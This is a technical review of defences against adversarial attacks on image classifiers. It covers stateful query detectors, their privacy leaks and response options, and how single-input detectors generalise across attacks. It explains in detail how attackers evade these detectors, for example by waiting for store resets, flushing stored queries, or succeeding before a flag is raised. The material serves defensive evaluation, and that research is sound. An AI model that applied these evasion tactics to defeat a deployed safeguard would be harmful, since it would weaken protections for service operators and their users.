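A shared store also creates a privacy problem. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that anyone with a copy of a picture can find out whether another customer has submitted it. They simulated customers sending 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to a service protected by Blacklight, then submitted those pictures and 1,000 others themselves. Blacklight rejected every picture that customers had already sent and none of the others.

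This leak could matter if someone wanted to know whether a particular medical scan had passed through a diagnostic service. They would need the scan or a very similar image, and could learn only about queries made since the last reset. As a possible remedy, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the detector wait for a randomly chosen number of similar queries before it flags one, but they did not test this. Keeping a separate store for each customer avoids the leak, because each customer's answers then depend only on their own queries.

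#### Memory and resets

Stored features take up little space. Chen and colleagues calculated that keeping 100 hours of encodings for a customer who constantly used Google's full query allowance would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month. Lee and colleagues needed at most about 25 megabytes in their ImageNet tests. They stored hashes in Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether an item has appeared before without keeping the item itself, and discarded groups of queries that had not grown recently.

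Every detector that stores queries must eventually delete them, and an attacker can wait for that. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes once Blacklight has wiped its store. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years with one reset a day. Label-only NES needed 65,837, or about 180 years. Blacklight can flag the second of two similar queries, so HopSkipJump got barely more than one useful answer per reset. With hourly resets, HopSkipJump would finish in about 46 days. The wait also applies to each picture separately, so an attacker could work on many unrelated pictures at the same time.

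Chen and colleagues compared two ways to limit an account's store, assuming that the attacker has one account and knows when the next query would cause a flag. The best attack they found against their detector would set off 97 flags:

- If the store keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times, which takes more than a year.
- If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the incriminating ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures each time. At $1.50 per thousand queries, this costs about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the detector.

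If a shared store holds a fixed number of queries, other customers' queries would push out the attacker's without the attacker doing anything. A busy service therefore needs to keep each query for a set time, or have a store large enough to hold many hours of its busiest traffic. But longer storage also produces more chance matches and gives a snooper more time to find out what others have sent.

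### What to do with a flagged query

The table compares five possible responses. Wang and colleagues list all of them, and Li and colleagues discuss banning, rejecting and misleading.

| Response | Effect on an honest customer | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Loses access to the service | That an earlier query set off the detector |
| Reject the query | Gets no answer for that picture | Exactly which query set off the detector |
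| Limit the account's queries | Has to wait | That the service suspects the account |
| Return the stored answer to a similar query | Gets an answer that is usually correct | Very little |
| Return a misleading answer | May get a wrong answer without knowing it | Little, if the answer is well designed |

Banning flagged accounts raises costs for an attacker who has to pay for new ones, but it also shuts out honest customers who are flagged by mistake. If false alarms were independent and the false positive rate were 0.1% per query, a ban after one flag would exclude 9.5% of honest customers within 100 queries, while a ban after three flags would exclude only about 0.02%. The customer with consecutive film frames would still reach three Blacklight flags after about 12 frames.

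The timing of a ban also gives the attacker information about the threshold. Chen and colleagues calculate that a careful attacker could learn about 5.6 bits per account, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They suggest delaying the ban until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. For an account that sends at most about a million queries, this leaves 21 possible moments for the ban, so its timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay lets the attacker send up to twice as many queries from each account, so an attack may need only half as many accounts.

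Wrongly rejecting a query denies an honest customer one answer, which may be acceptable if false alarms are rare. Li and colleagues chose rejection for Blacklight because it works even when attackers have many accounts, provided that the detector flags most of an attack's queries. Its main weakness is that the attacker learns immediately whether each query was flagged, and can use this to work out how different the next one has to be.

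**Returning a stored answer** avoids this signal. Wang and colleagues propose that AdvQDet repeat the earlier output when a query closely resembles an earlier one. Score-based NES compares the scores of two opposite noisy copies, so if both receive the same stored score, they cancel and the estimated gradient is zero. If all of HopSkipJump's noisy copies receive the same label, their average no longer points in a useful direction.

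An honest customer who uploads a photograph twice gets the right answer both times. The risk is greater when a small change matters. If someone has just entered the edge of a camera's view, the service might repeat its answer for the empty room. An attacker who receives probabilities may also notice that two different pictures have identical probabilities. A repeated answer is much harder to notice if the service returns only labels, since similar pictures usually have the same label anyway.

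**Misleading answers** are the hardest response to design. Li and colleagues point out that producing them takes extra computation and records, and that the operator must avoid giving the attacker a valid answer by mistake. Wang and colleagues add that altered outputs may still reveal something about the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes changing the scores to mislead attackers about the gradient while keeping predictions correct and scores usable. In its experiments, this greatly reduced attack success rates without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures. A customer who needs only the label should therefore lose little from a false alarm, but one who relies on exact probabilities might receive distorted values.

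## Testing query detectors on other attack families

Designers can test a detector only on attacks they know about, but an operator needs to know how it will perform against others. That depends on how closely a new attack's queries resemble those of the attacks the designers had in mind. Three kinds of test look at this:

- **A held-out attack from a known family.** The designers train or tune the detector on some boundary-following attacks, for example, and test it on another.
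- **An attack from another query-based family.** The designers might leave out random search altogether, then test the detector on the Square attack.
- **A transfer attack.** The service receives a finished adversarial example without any search before it.

Most published results come from the first kind of test, or from attacks that the detector had already seen.

### What each detector had already seen

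Park and colleagues trained GWAD on six attacks with Euclidean perturbation budgets: NES, SimBA, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and Sign-Flip. Because SimBA is a random search, the training data included all three query-based families. The Square attack is also a random search, but it changes large blocks of the image, which leaves a different trace in the queries than SimBA's changes to single pixels or patterns.

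Li and colleagues trained QPA's shape check on sequences from every attack in their tests and tuned its settings on HopSkipJump, so none of their unmodified attacks was held out. Wang and colleagues trained AdvQDet's encoder on altered pictures and white-box adversarial examples but not on query sequences, so all seven of their test attacks were new to it. Blacklight needs no training, but Li and colleagues chose settings that worked well on their five test attacks.

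In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues retested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The table combines their result for GWAD against Square with the defence papers' results on CIFAR-10. An asterisk marks attacks that the designers used to train the detector or choose its settings. The figures are detection coverage, except for AdvQDet's, which are the share of attacks flagged within five queries. A range means different teams got different results, except for GWAD against Square, where Ali and colleagues measured 8.7% with an L∞ budget of 0.01 and 0.7% with a budget of 0.05.

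| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD | QPA | AdvQDet (within five queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | 97–100%* | 95–98% | 100%* | 99%* | 98% |
| HopSkipJump | 95–98%* | 97–99% | 100%* | 89%* | 100% |
| QEBA | 95–97% | 97% | 100% | 76%* | 100% |
| SurFree | 7–99% | 53–71% | 100% | 81%* | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 21–69%* | 38–75% | 99.98%* | 94%* | 100% |
| Square | 99% | 96% | 0.7–8.7% | 100%* | 100% |
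| SimBA | not tested | not tested | 100%* | not tested | not tested |
| ECO | 99.6%* | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

PIHA's figures have no asterisks, but some may overstate how well it works, because Li and colleagues adjusted its threshold to get the best performance in their comparison with QPA.

A detector can miss many of an attack's queries even when it was trained on that attack. QPA flagged only 76% of QEBA's queries on CIFAR-10, although its training data included QEBA, while Blacklight and PIHA flagged more than 95%. AdvQDet was not trained on any of the attacks, yet it flagged at least 96% of attack runs within five queries for every combination of attack and dataset. It was slowest to flag some runs of NES, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the strong noise in their version of NES distorts the encodings.

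Blacklight is weakest against the Boundary Attack. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that it flagged 61.6% of that attack's queries and over 98% of the queries from each of the other four attacks. It flagged 64.0% of Boundary Attack queries on traffic signs, 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 94.9% on ImageNet. Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 gave only 23.96% for Blacklight and 38.08% for PIHA.

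#### Why teams disagree about the same detector

The largest disagreement in the table is over Blacklight's coverage of SurFree, which Park and colleagues measured at 98.77% and Li and colleagues at 7%. The results probably differ because the two teams stopped their attacks at different points. Park and colleagues let each attack use its full allowance of 5,000 queries, even if it had already succeeded. Li and colleagues stopped each attack at its first success, which took SurFree an average of 167 queries when there was no defence.

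Suppose Blacklight flags 7% of the first 167 queries and all of the next 4,833, which an attacker would use only to bring an image that already fools the model closer to the original. Its coverage over the whole run would be 97%, but the 7% figure is more useful to an operator who wants to stop the attack before it succeeds.

Run length may also explain why two papers report very different coverage for Blacklight against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet. The Blacklight paper reports 94.9% for targeted attacks that took a median of 69,509 queries, while the QPA paper reports 3% for untargeted attacks that took 6,468 on average. The attack's steps shrink as it proceeds, so a longer run contains a larger share of queries that Blacklight can match.

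### How new QEBA and SurFree were to GWAD

GWAD flagged all queries from QEBA and SurFree, the two attacks that Park and colleagues had kept out of its training data. This result is sound, but it is little evidence of how well GWAD detects other families of attack.

QEBA is built on HopSkipJump and differs mainly in drawing its noise from a smaller set of patterns. Its cosines should therefore also average −1/2, but with a somewhat larger spread because the noise has fewer independent directions. If QEBA used a sixteenth as many directions, the standard deviation would rise fourfold, from about 0.011 to 0.044, still far below the 0.385 that Park and colleagues' measurements imply for harmless CIFAR-10 pictures. QEBA should therefore produce the sharp peak at −1/2 that GWAD had learned to recognise.

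Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the two attacks look alike, at least at the start. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged each attack after an average of 7.28 queries, PIHA after 7.77 and AdvQDet after 2.90. These figures cover only the first few queries, before the attacks' different noise patterns have had much effect.

SurFree was a harder test because it does not estimate a gradient. But it does follow the decision boundary, as do the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which were in GWAD's training data. Both tests therefore used a held-out attack from a family that GWAD was trained on. GWAD's perfect scores are good evidence that it recognises boundary-following attacks in general, but they don't show how well it detects attacks that search in other ways.

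### The 2026 re-evaluation

Ali and colleagues chose the three detectors because their designers had reported attack success rates at or near zero, even for attackers who adapt to the defence. In their tests, the attacker could see the classifier's scores and mostly had an L∞ budget.

#### GWAD

The test of GWAD used the unmodified Square attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 8,000 queries. GWAD's window of 256 cosines was filled before the attack began, so GWAD could raise a flag from the start.

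| Result | L∞ budget 0.01 | L∞ budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 63.8% | 99.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded within GWAD's original Euclidean limit | 63.7% | 14.9% |
| Queries that GWAD flagged | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The smaller budget, 0.01, gives the fairer test because almost every success there also met Park and colleagues' original limit, a tenth of the image's Euclidean length. Most successes at 0.05 exceeded that limit, since the changes could be five times as large. The 99.8% success rate at 0.05 therefore partly reflects a more generous budget, but the 63.7% rate at 0.01 cannot be explained by one.

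#### QPA

On 200 ImageNet pictures protected by QPA, the standard Square attack succeeded 1.0% of the time with a Euclidean budget of either 0.5 or 1.0, and 32.5% of the time with an L∞ budget of 0.05. Ali and colleagues then restarted the failed attacks from new random points, and after four restarts the total success rate rose to 41.5%.

They conclude that the distance measure makes a substantial difference. But the L∞ and Euclidean budgets they compare also differ greatly in size. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 permits a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05 × √150,528, or 19.4. If the Euclidean budgets are ordinary distances, the L∞ attacker could move each picture 19 to 39 times as far. A fairer comparison would use budgets at which Square succeeds equally often without a defence.

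The restarts helped less than one might expect. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of succeeding on each picture, five runs would have succeeded on 86% of the pictures (1 − 0.675⁵). The actual figure was less than half of that, so some pictures must be much easier to attack than others, and a single run succeeds on most of the easy ones.

#### AdvQDet

AdvQDet performed best. The standard Square attack succeeded on 4.5% of the ImageNet pictures, and each time the model misclassified the first query. A detector that compares queries with earlier ones cannot prevent this, because the first query has no earlier ones to be compared with.

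However, AdvQDet often confused similar traffic signs. At the threshold Wang and colleagues used for these pictures, 72.63% of the 80 km/h signs and 31.84% of the 30 km/h signs triggered a false alarm by resembling a sign of another class. For stop signs, the rate was 0.50%. These false alarms matter more for AdvQDet than for a detector that rejects queries, because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored output for the similar picture. A customer could upload an 80 km/h sign and get the label of a different speed limit. The excellent detection results that Wang and colleagues reported on the same dataset did not reveal this problem.

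#### The authors' explanation

Ali and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in the original evaluations. Park and colleagues had not tested GWAD with L∞ budgets or restarts and had tried few unseen attacks. Li and colleagues had used an L∞ budget for only one of the attacks in their QPA tests. These gaps explain why the designers did not notice the weaknesses, but not why Square's queries get past the detectors, which Ali and colleagues did not test experimentally.

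### Three causes of failure

A detector can miss an attack because the attack does not leave the trace the detector is designed to find, because the attack ends before enough queries have accumulated, or because the detector has learned a rule that separates only the attacks it was trained on from harmless traffic. Retraining helps in the third case, but it cannot recover the missing trace in the first.

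#### The trace is absent

Transfer attacks are the clearest example, as the papers on the 2019 detector, Blacklight and AdvQDet all acknowledge. The attacks that fooled the classifier with their first query are similar, although they were not transfer attacks.

A transfer attacker whose first image fails may send another version of it, and a similarity detector could match the two. It is unclear how much this helps in practice. According to Ali and colleagues, no one has systematically tested stateful detectors against transfer attacks.

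An attack may also leave a trace that is too weak for a particular detector. When Wang and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, Blacklight needed 238 queries on average to flag it and AdvQDet needed three. The attack's queries must therefore have resembled one another from the start, but in a way that Blacklight's hashes could not detect. Li and colleagues attribute the older detectors' poor results on the Boundary Attack and SurFree to overly high similarity thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more of these queries but also raise more false alarms.

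#### The attack ends too soon

Square probably succeeded against QPA because some of its attacks finished before QPA had enough queries to detect them. QPA ignores graphs with fewer than about 15 queries, so an attack that succeeds within the first dozen escapes it. QPA flagged 98.1% of Square's queries, yet 32.5% of the attacks succeeded. In a run of 700 queries, the limit Ali and colleagues describe for their ImageNet tests, the unflagged 1.9% is about 13 queries. Li and colleagues had seen the same thing on CIFAR-10, where adaptive versions of Square and QEBA succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. They explain that these attacks need fewer than ten queries on some pictures.

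Each time the service empties its store of queries, the attacker gets another set of unexamined queries. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who pauses at each flag and waits for QPA's daily reset would need 333 days. They divide the average number of queries per attack (6,721) by the average number before the first flag (about 20). But the 6,721 average includes very slow attacks. For Square on ImageNet, they report 346 queries per attack and a first flag after 17.8, which gives 19 days.

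A detector that needs only one earlier query for comparison is less exposed to attacks that use few queries. To simulate much faster attacks on Blacklight, Li and colleagues took recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 and kept only a few evenly spaced queries from each.

| Attack | Detected with 100 queries kept | Detected with 10 queries kept |
|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | 100% | 95% |
| NES, label-only | 100% | 31% |
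| Boundary Attack | 90% | 48% |
| ECO | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 91% |

They also simulated an attacker who knew the gradient exactly and needed only 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight detected 81% of those attacks. The thinned recordings are only a rough guide, because removing most of a slow attack's queries leaves larger gaps between those that remain, and a real attack that finished in ten queries would choose its steps differently.

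Some attacks can succeed before a detector flags them, even if the average number of queries before the first flag is low. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PIHA first flagged Square after 2.96 queries on average, but 28% of the attacks succeeded. Square needed only 17 queries on average without a defence, so some runs must have finished almost immediately. The 2019 detector, which needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, would miss a typical run entirely.

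#### The learned rule is too narrow

GWAD's failure against Square could have either of two causes, depending on the budget.

With the budget of 0.05, Square may finish too soon for GWAD to detect it. If GWAD's window was filled in advance with 256 cosines from ordinary pictures, an attack that succeeds after 17 queries replaces only about 15 of them, or 6% of the window, with cosines from three attack queries in a row. GWAD also failed when Park and colleagues mixed ten harmless pictures with each attack query, which left about 7% of the cosines undisturbed. A window of 16 queries, which worked well in their tests, might catch more of these attacks.

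Early success cannot fully explain the result at 0.01, where 36.2% of the attacks failed and presumably used all 8,000 queries. GWAD's overall rate was 8.7%, so even if it flagged nothing in the successful runs, it flagged at most 24% of the queries in the failed ones (8.7/36.2). The window would have contained only attack queries for nearly all of each failed run, yet GWAD still usually classified it as harmless.

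A calculation suggests why. In the L∞ version of Square, every value in every query is the original value either plus or minus the budget. Suppose the attacker tries three squares in a row, none of them overlapping, and rejects the first two. Let a, b and c be the Euclidean lengths of the changes that the three squares make to the current best picture. The cosine between the two changes from query to query is then

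cos θ = −b² / √((a² + b²)(b² + c²)).

If all three lengths are equal, the cosine is −0.5. If b is twice as long as the other two, the cosine is −0.8, and if b is half as long, it is −0.2. HopSkipJump's noise patterns all have nearly the same length, so its cosines form a sharp peak at −0.5. Square's changes vary in length because a new square alters only the values that are not already at the level it sets, so its cosines should spread out around −0.5.

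Harmless photographs produce a similar spread for the same reason. GWAD's training data represented harmless traffic with broad bell curves, two of which were centred on −0.5. A network trained to separate those curves from the sharp peaks of six attacks could easily mistake Square's cosines for those of harmless traffic.

Square's queries do have a distinctive trace, however. Each value can take only two levels, so it cannot change in the same direction twice in a row. The product of its two successive changes is therefore never positive, and neither is the cosine, whether or not the squares overlap. If harmless cosines followed a bell curve with the mean and variance that Park and colleagues measured, about 10% would be positive, or 26 in a window of 256, so unrelated photographs would very rarely produce a window with none. GWAD's network could recognise its six training attacks without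 this difference, so it may never have learned to use it.

A researcher could easily test this explanation by adding recorded Square queries to GWAD's training data and running the attack again on new pictures. If GWAD then detected the attack, the trace was already there and the original rule was too narrow. If GWAD still missed it, the angles probably do not separate Square from harmless traffic well enough.

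### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Testing a detector against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack to suit the defence, is different from testing it on an unfamiliar attack. In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who transformed each picture before sending it, so that the queries would resemble one another less but still reveal something about the original. They concluded that the detector remained secure. When they disguised NES by changing the brightness of its queries, for example, the detector still raised hundreds of flags.

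Transformed queries also did little against later detectors, with some exceptions. In the QPA paper, Li and colleagues report average success rates of 7.79% against Blacklight, 7.72% against PIHA and 0.29% against QPA. But on photographs of celebrities' faces, the Boundary Attack with transformed queries succeeded 96% of the time against Blacklight and 54% against PIHA. The averages for those two detectors therefore greatly understate the risk to a face-recognition service.

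The papers that introduced GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet report that more capable adaptive attackers later raised success rates against Blacklight and PIHA from near zero to mostly above 70%. The same kind of attacker succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against QPA and never against AdvQDet. Against GWAD, it failed with versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA and succeeded 5% of the time with a version of Square.

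The comparison is less favourable to the new detectors than it looks, because researchers designed these adaptive attacks to defeat similarity detectors. GWAD uses angles, so making queries less similar need not help an attack evade it, and may even make the attack easier to detect. Ali and colleagues found that GWAD is better at detecting a version of Square that changes several squares at once than at detecting the original. The 5% success rate that Park and colleagues measured for an adaptive version of Square therefore did not indicate that the ordinary attack would succeed more than half the time.

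Ali and colleagues also designed a new attack to target AdvQDet's weaknesses. With the same budget as Wang and colleagues, it succeeded on 21% of ImageNet images in one run and 39% after nine restarts.

### Checks for future evaluations

Ali and colleagues recommend that the designers of any new stateful detector measure false alarms, test L∞ budgets as well as Euclidean ones, try several realistic budgets, restart failed attacks, and design an adaptive attack for that detector. The false-alarm tests should use the same threshold that produced the detection results and include similar pictures with different labels, such as speed-limit signs.

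The disagreements between studies point to several further checks:

1. **Leave out a whole family.** Designers of a trained detector could remove every random search from the training data, test the detector on SimBA and Square, and then do the same for the other families. Leaving out one attack at a time is not enough if a close relative remains, as HopSkipJump did when Park and colleagues tested GWAD on QEBA.
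2. **Run each attack without the defence.** The undefended run should use the same pictures, budget and query limit. If the attack rarely succeeds even then, a low success rate against the detector means little.
3. **Measure coverage up to the first success.** Queries that an attacker sends afterwards can turn a coverage of 7% into one of 97%.
4. **Say what happens after a flag.** Li and colleagues report that Blacklight reduced the success of unmodified attacks to zero, although it flagged only 1% of the Boundary Attack's queries on pictures of faces. That is plausible if one flag ends the attack, but not if the attacker loses a single answer and carries on.
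5. **Count the answers an attacker gets before the first flag.** The full distribution is more useful than the average, and designers should compare it with the number of queries that the fastest attacks need.
6. **Fill the query store with realistic traffic.** A window full of ordinary pictures can hide a short attack, while an empty store gives the detector nothing to compare. Designers should test both, and also an attack that begins just after a reset.
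7. **Include a transfer attack.** Its success rate on the first query shows how much risk remains even if the detector stops every search.

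## Single-input detectors trained on one attack and tested on another

An operator needs a single-input detector to catch a transfer attack that sends only the finished picture. Designers usually build one by running an attack and training a second classifier to separate the results from clean pictures. Testing the detector on other attacks shows whether it has learned something that all adversarial examples share or only the marks that one attack leaves.

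Designers mostly train on white-box attacks, which are quick to run. Four appear repeatedly in these studies:

- **FGSM** computes the gradient once and changes every value by the full perturbation budget.
- **PGD** takes many smaller steps of the same kind. BIM is a close variant.
- **C&W** searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- **DeepFool** repeatedly steps towards the nearest part of the decision boundary until it has crossed it.

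### What the detectors measure

Some detectors examine the network's hidden layers, each of which turns the picture into a new list of numbers. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes one that fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class's numbers. It then measures how far a new picture lies from each distribution, allowing for the distribution's shape (the Mahalanobis distance). A simple classifier combines the distances from several layers into one score. Another detector, KD-BU, measures how densely the training pictures are packed around the new one. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that such detectors depend on the network they examine, so replacing that network changes their inputs.

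Another detector, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's predicted probabilities for a picture and for a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels. The probabilities are usually similar for a clean picture but often differ for an adversarial example.

A third approach uses the picture's frequency content. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a detector that processes CIFAR-10 pictures as follows:

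1. **Collect examples.** The designer runs an attack on clean pictures and keeps both versions.
2. **Split each picture into waves.** A Fourier transform describes each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine alternation.
3. **Keep the strengths.** The detector records how strong each wave is and ignores its position. This gives 3,072 numbers per picture.
4. **Train a classifier.** A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, learns which strengths distinguish the two groups.
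5. **Judge new pictures.** The detector repeats steps 2 and 3 on each new picture and flags it if the forest votes "adversarial".

This can work because smooth areas of a photograph contain little fine alternation, so even faint noise stands out there. For example, in a row of four grey pixels, the strength of the finest wave is |x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄|. If all four pixels are 0.50, the strength is 0. If an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03, the strength rises to 0.12, while the row's total brightness stays the same.

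### MEAD and the all-attacks rule

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) trained three detectors on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. They tested these detectors, and two others that use only clean data, on many other attacks, including C&W, DeepFool, Square, HopSkipJump and an attack that shifts and rotates the image. They also ran the gradient-based attacks with four different objectives, the quantities an attack tries to increase.

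For each clean picture, the evaluation grouped the attacks by distance measure and budget and kept every result that fooled the classifier. The detector scored a success only if it flagged all the results in the group. Under this rule, a detector that independently caught each of four attacks 90% of the time would score only 66% (0.9⁴).

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for L∞ attacks. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean picture, so guessing gives 50%. NSS measures statistical regularities of natural photographs, LID measures how a picture's neighbours are spaced in the hidden layers, and MagNet checks how well a network trained on clean pictures can reconstruct the input.

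| Detector | Trained on | AUC, one objective | AUC, all objectives | Clean pictures flagged when 95% of attacks are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | PGD | 76.9% | 71.9% | 62.0% |
| KD-BU | PGD | 64.8% | 36.8% | 96.9% |
| LID | PGD | 75.7% | 53.8% | 90.8% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean data | 73.0% | 52.7% | 81.1% |
| MagNet | Clean data | 79.2% | 78.0% | 46.1% |

Even MagNet, the best of the five, would flag nearly half of harmless images at that setting. Some perturbation budgets were as large as 0.5, about sixteen times the usual 8/255. This probably made the detectors look better, since Granese and colleagues found large changes easier to detect.

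The all-attacks rule is appropriate when an attacker can try several methods and resubmit, but it is too harsh on the detector when the attacker gets a single attempt and cannot tell which image will pass. Scores also fall as a group gets larger, so the score for an L∞ group with five attacks is not comparable with the score for a group that contains only PGD.

### Results for individual pairs of attacks

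MEAD combines attacks, so it does not show which changes of attack make detection worse. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) trained detectors on FGSM and tested them on other attacks one at a time, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255 for the L∞ attacks. The table compares these results with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack. The paper's own detector, DSS, repeatedly removes and refills parts of an image and measures how much the image and the classifier's output change.

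| Detector | PGD, trained on PGD | PGD, trained on FGSM | Square, trained on Square | Square, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 97.69% | 94.26% | 88.47% | 84.64% |
| KD-BU | 97.89% | 2.73% | 87.24% | 87.23% |
| LID | 94.78% | 82.65% | 91.08% | 68.43% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.54% | 29.83% | 85.55% | 71.51% |
| DSS | 99.39% | 94.35% | 97.05% | 87.78% |

All figures are AUCs. KD-BU does far worse than guessing on PGD, although PGD is closely related to FGSM. Its result for Square, which searches completely differently, hardly changed. How an attack searches is therefore a poor guide to whether a single-input detector will recognise the resulting image. DSS was the best detector in most tests that used the same attack for training and testing, but feature squeezing, a much simpler method, had a higher average across all five unfamiliar attacks (91.14% compared with 88.55%).

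Detectors do often perform better on attacks that resemble the one they were trained on, which can make them look more general than they are. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on other gradient-based attacks, most of them variants of FGSM. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 84.39%. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) found that one older detector trained on a version of FGSM recognised only its variants. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) found that, on recordings of brain activity, many detectors trained on FGSM still recognised PGD but did far worse on C&W.

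Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2021), were more optimistic. They trained only a linear classifier on the 2,048 output numbers of a network that had learned to describe ImageNet pictures without labels. Their eight attacks included PGD, C&W, recolouring and spatial distortion, but none that searches by querying the target.

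A detector trained on 100 examples of one attack averaged 64.7% accuracy on the other attacks, where guessing would give 50%. Training on seven attacks, with 20 examples of each, gave 71.1% on the eighth. Moayeri and Feizi call this surprisingly good generalisation, and 71.1% is close to the 74.3% reached by a detector trained on 25 examples of all eight attacks. But accuracy was low even when the detector had trained on every attack, and a detector trained on the other seven attacks scored only 51.1% on C&W.

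### Why AutoAttack is a poor test of a detector

Many researchers measure robustness with AutoAttack, which runs two versions of PGD, a boundary attack called FAB and then Square. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) showed that simple frequency features detect its pictures very accurately. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues then compared it with other attacks, training the frequency detector separately for each one. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed the following shares:

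| Attack | Success without a detector | Adversarial examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% |
| C&W | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

AutoAttack and DeepFool fooled the undefended classifier equally often, but only DeepFool's images regularly got past the detector. The detector had been trained on DeepFool examples, so this was not a failure to generalise. DeepFool's changes were too small to leave enough trace in the images' frequencies. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the reported scores imply that the AutoAttack detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean ones.

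Larger pictures made AutoAttack even easier to detect. The detector missed 11.00% of AutoAttack's examples on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, but only 4.33% at 64 × 64. For DeepFool, the miss rate fell only slightly, from 53.00% to 48.33%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. That is a fair objection to using it to test detectors, though AutoAttack is meant to measure how robust a classifier is without other protection.

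A high detection rate on AutoAttack is also little evidence that a detector can catch Square. AutoAttack passes a picture to the next method only if the previous one failed. PGD alone succeeded on more than 99% of pictures here, so Square probably contributed almost none of the adversarial examples.

### Tests with black-box attacks since 2025

More recent studies test black-box attacks directly. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers describing properties such as its frequencies, edges and textures. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) turns the activity in the classifier's hidden layers into a graph and trains a neural network to classify the graph. The table gives the accuracy of the simplest version of FeatureLens and of NeuroTrace. DAmageNet is a ready-made set of black-box adversarial examples, SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients,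 and SIT is a transfer attack.

| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | PGD | FGSM 97.85%, C&W 98.00%, DAmageNet 97.00% |
| Image features | C&W | FGSM 98.25%, PGD 98.35%, DAmageNet 88.79% |
| Activity graph | White-box attacks | Square 98.33%, SPSA 98.33%, SIT 98.33% |
| Activity graph | Black-box attacks | FGSM 100%, PGD 96.67%, AutoAttack 100% |

These figures are much higher than MEAD's, but the activity-graph test was easy because it allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255. The test also appears to have been very small, since every percentage fits a set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial pictures, with each 98.33% meaning one error in 60. A detector that catches all 30 adversarial pictures could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Building each graph took 16 to 21 seconds for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so Ben Hmida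 and Khan recommend the method mainly for investigating pictures afterwards.

The weakest image-feature result, 88.79% on DAmageNet, came with an AUC of 97.97%. The detector still ranked most adversarial examples above clean images, but the threshold that suited C&W was wrong for DAmageNet. In an extreme case reported in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.001 would have raised a detector's accuracy on weak PGD examples to over 99%.

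Setting the threshold on clean pictures instead, to give a chosen false positive rate, would recover some of the lost accuracy. It is hard to tell how much from the AUC, because it averages over every possible threshold. In one of Ben Hmida and Khan's same-attack tests, the detector had an AUC of 99.68% but caught 89% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It would catch fewer in a service that needs a false positive rate of 0.1%.

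False alarms are also the weak point of *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). Its detector, trained on PGD and a one-step gradient attack, caught 98% to 100% of the examples from four other attacks, including one labelled SQ, probably Square. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, its accuracies of 93.5% to 97.5% imply that it flagged 5% to 11% of the clean ones.

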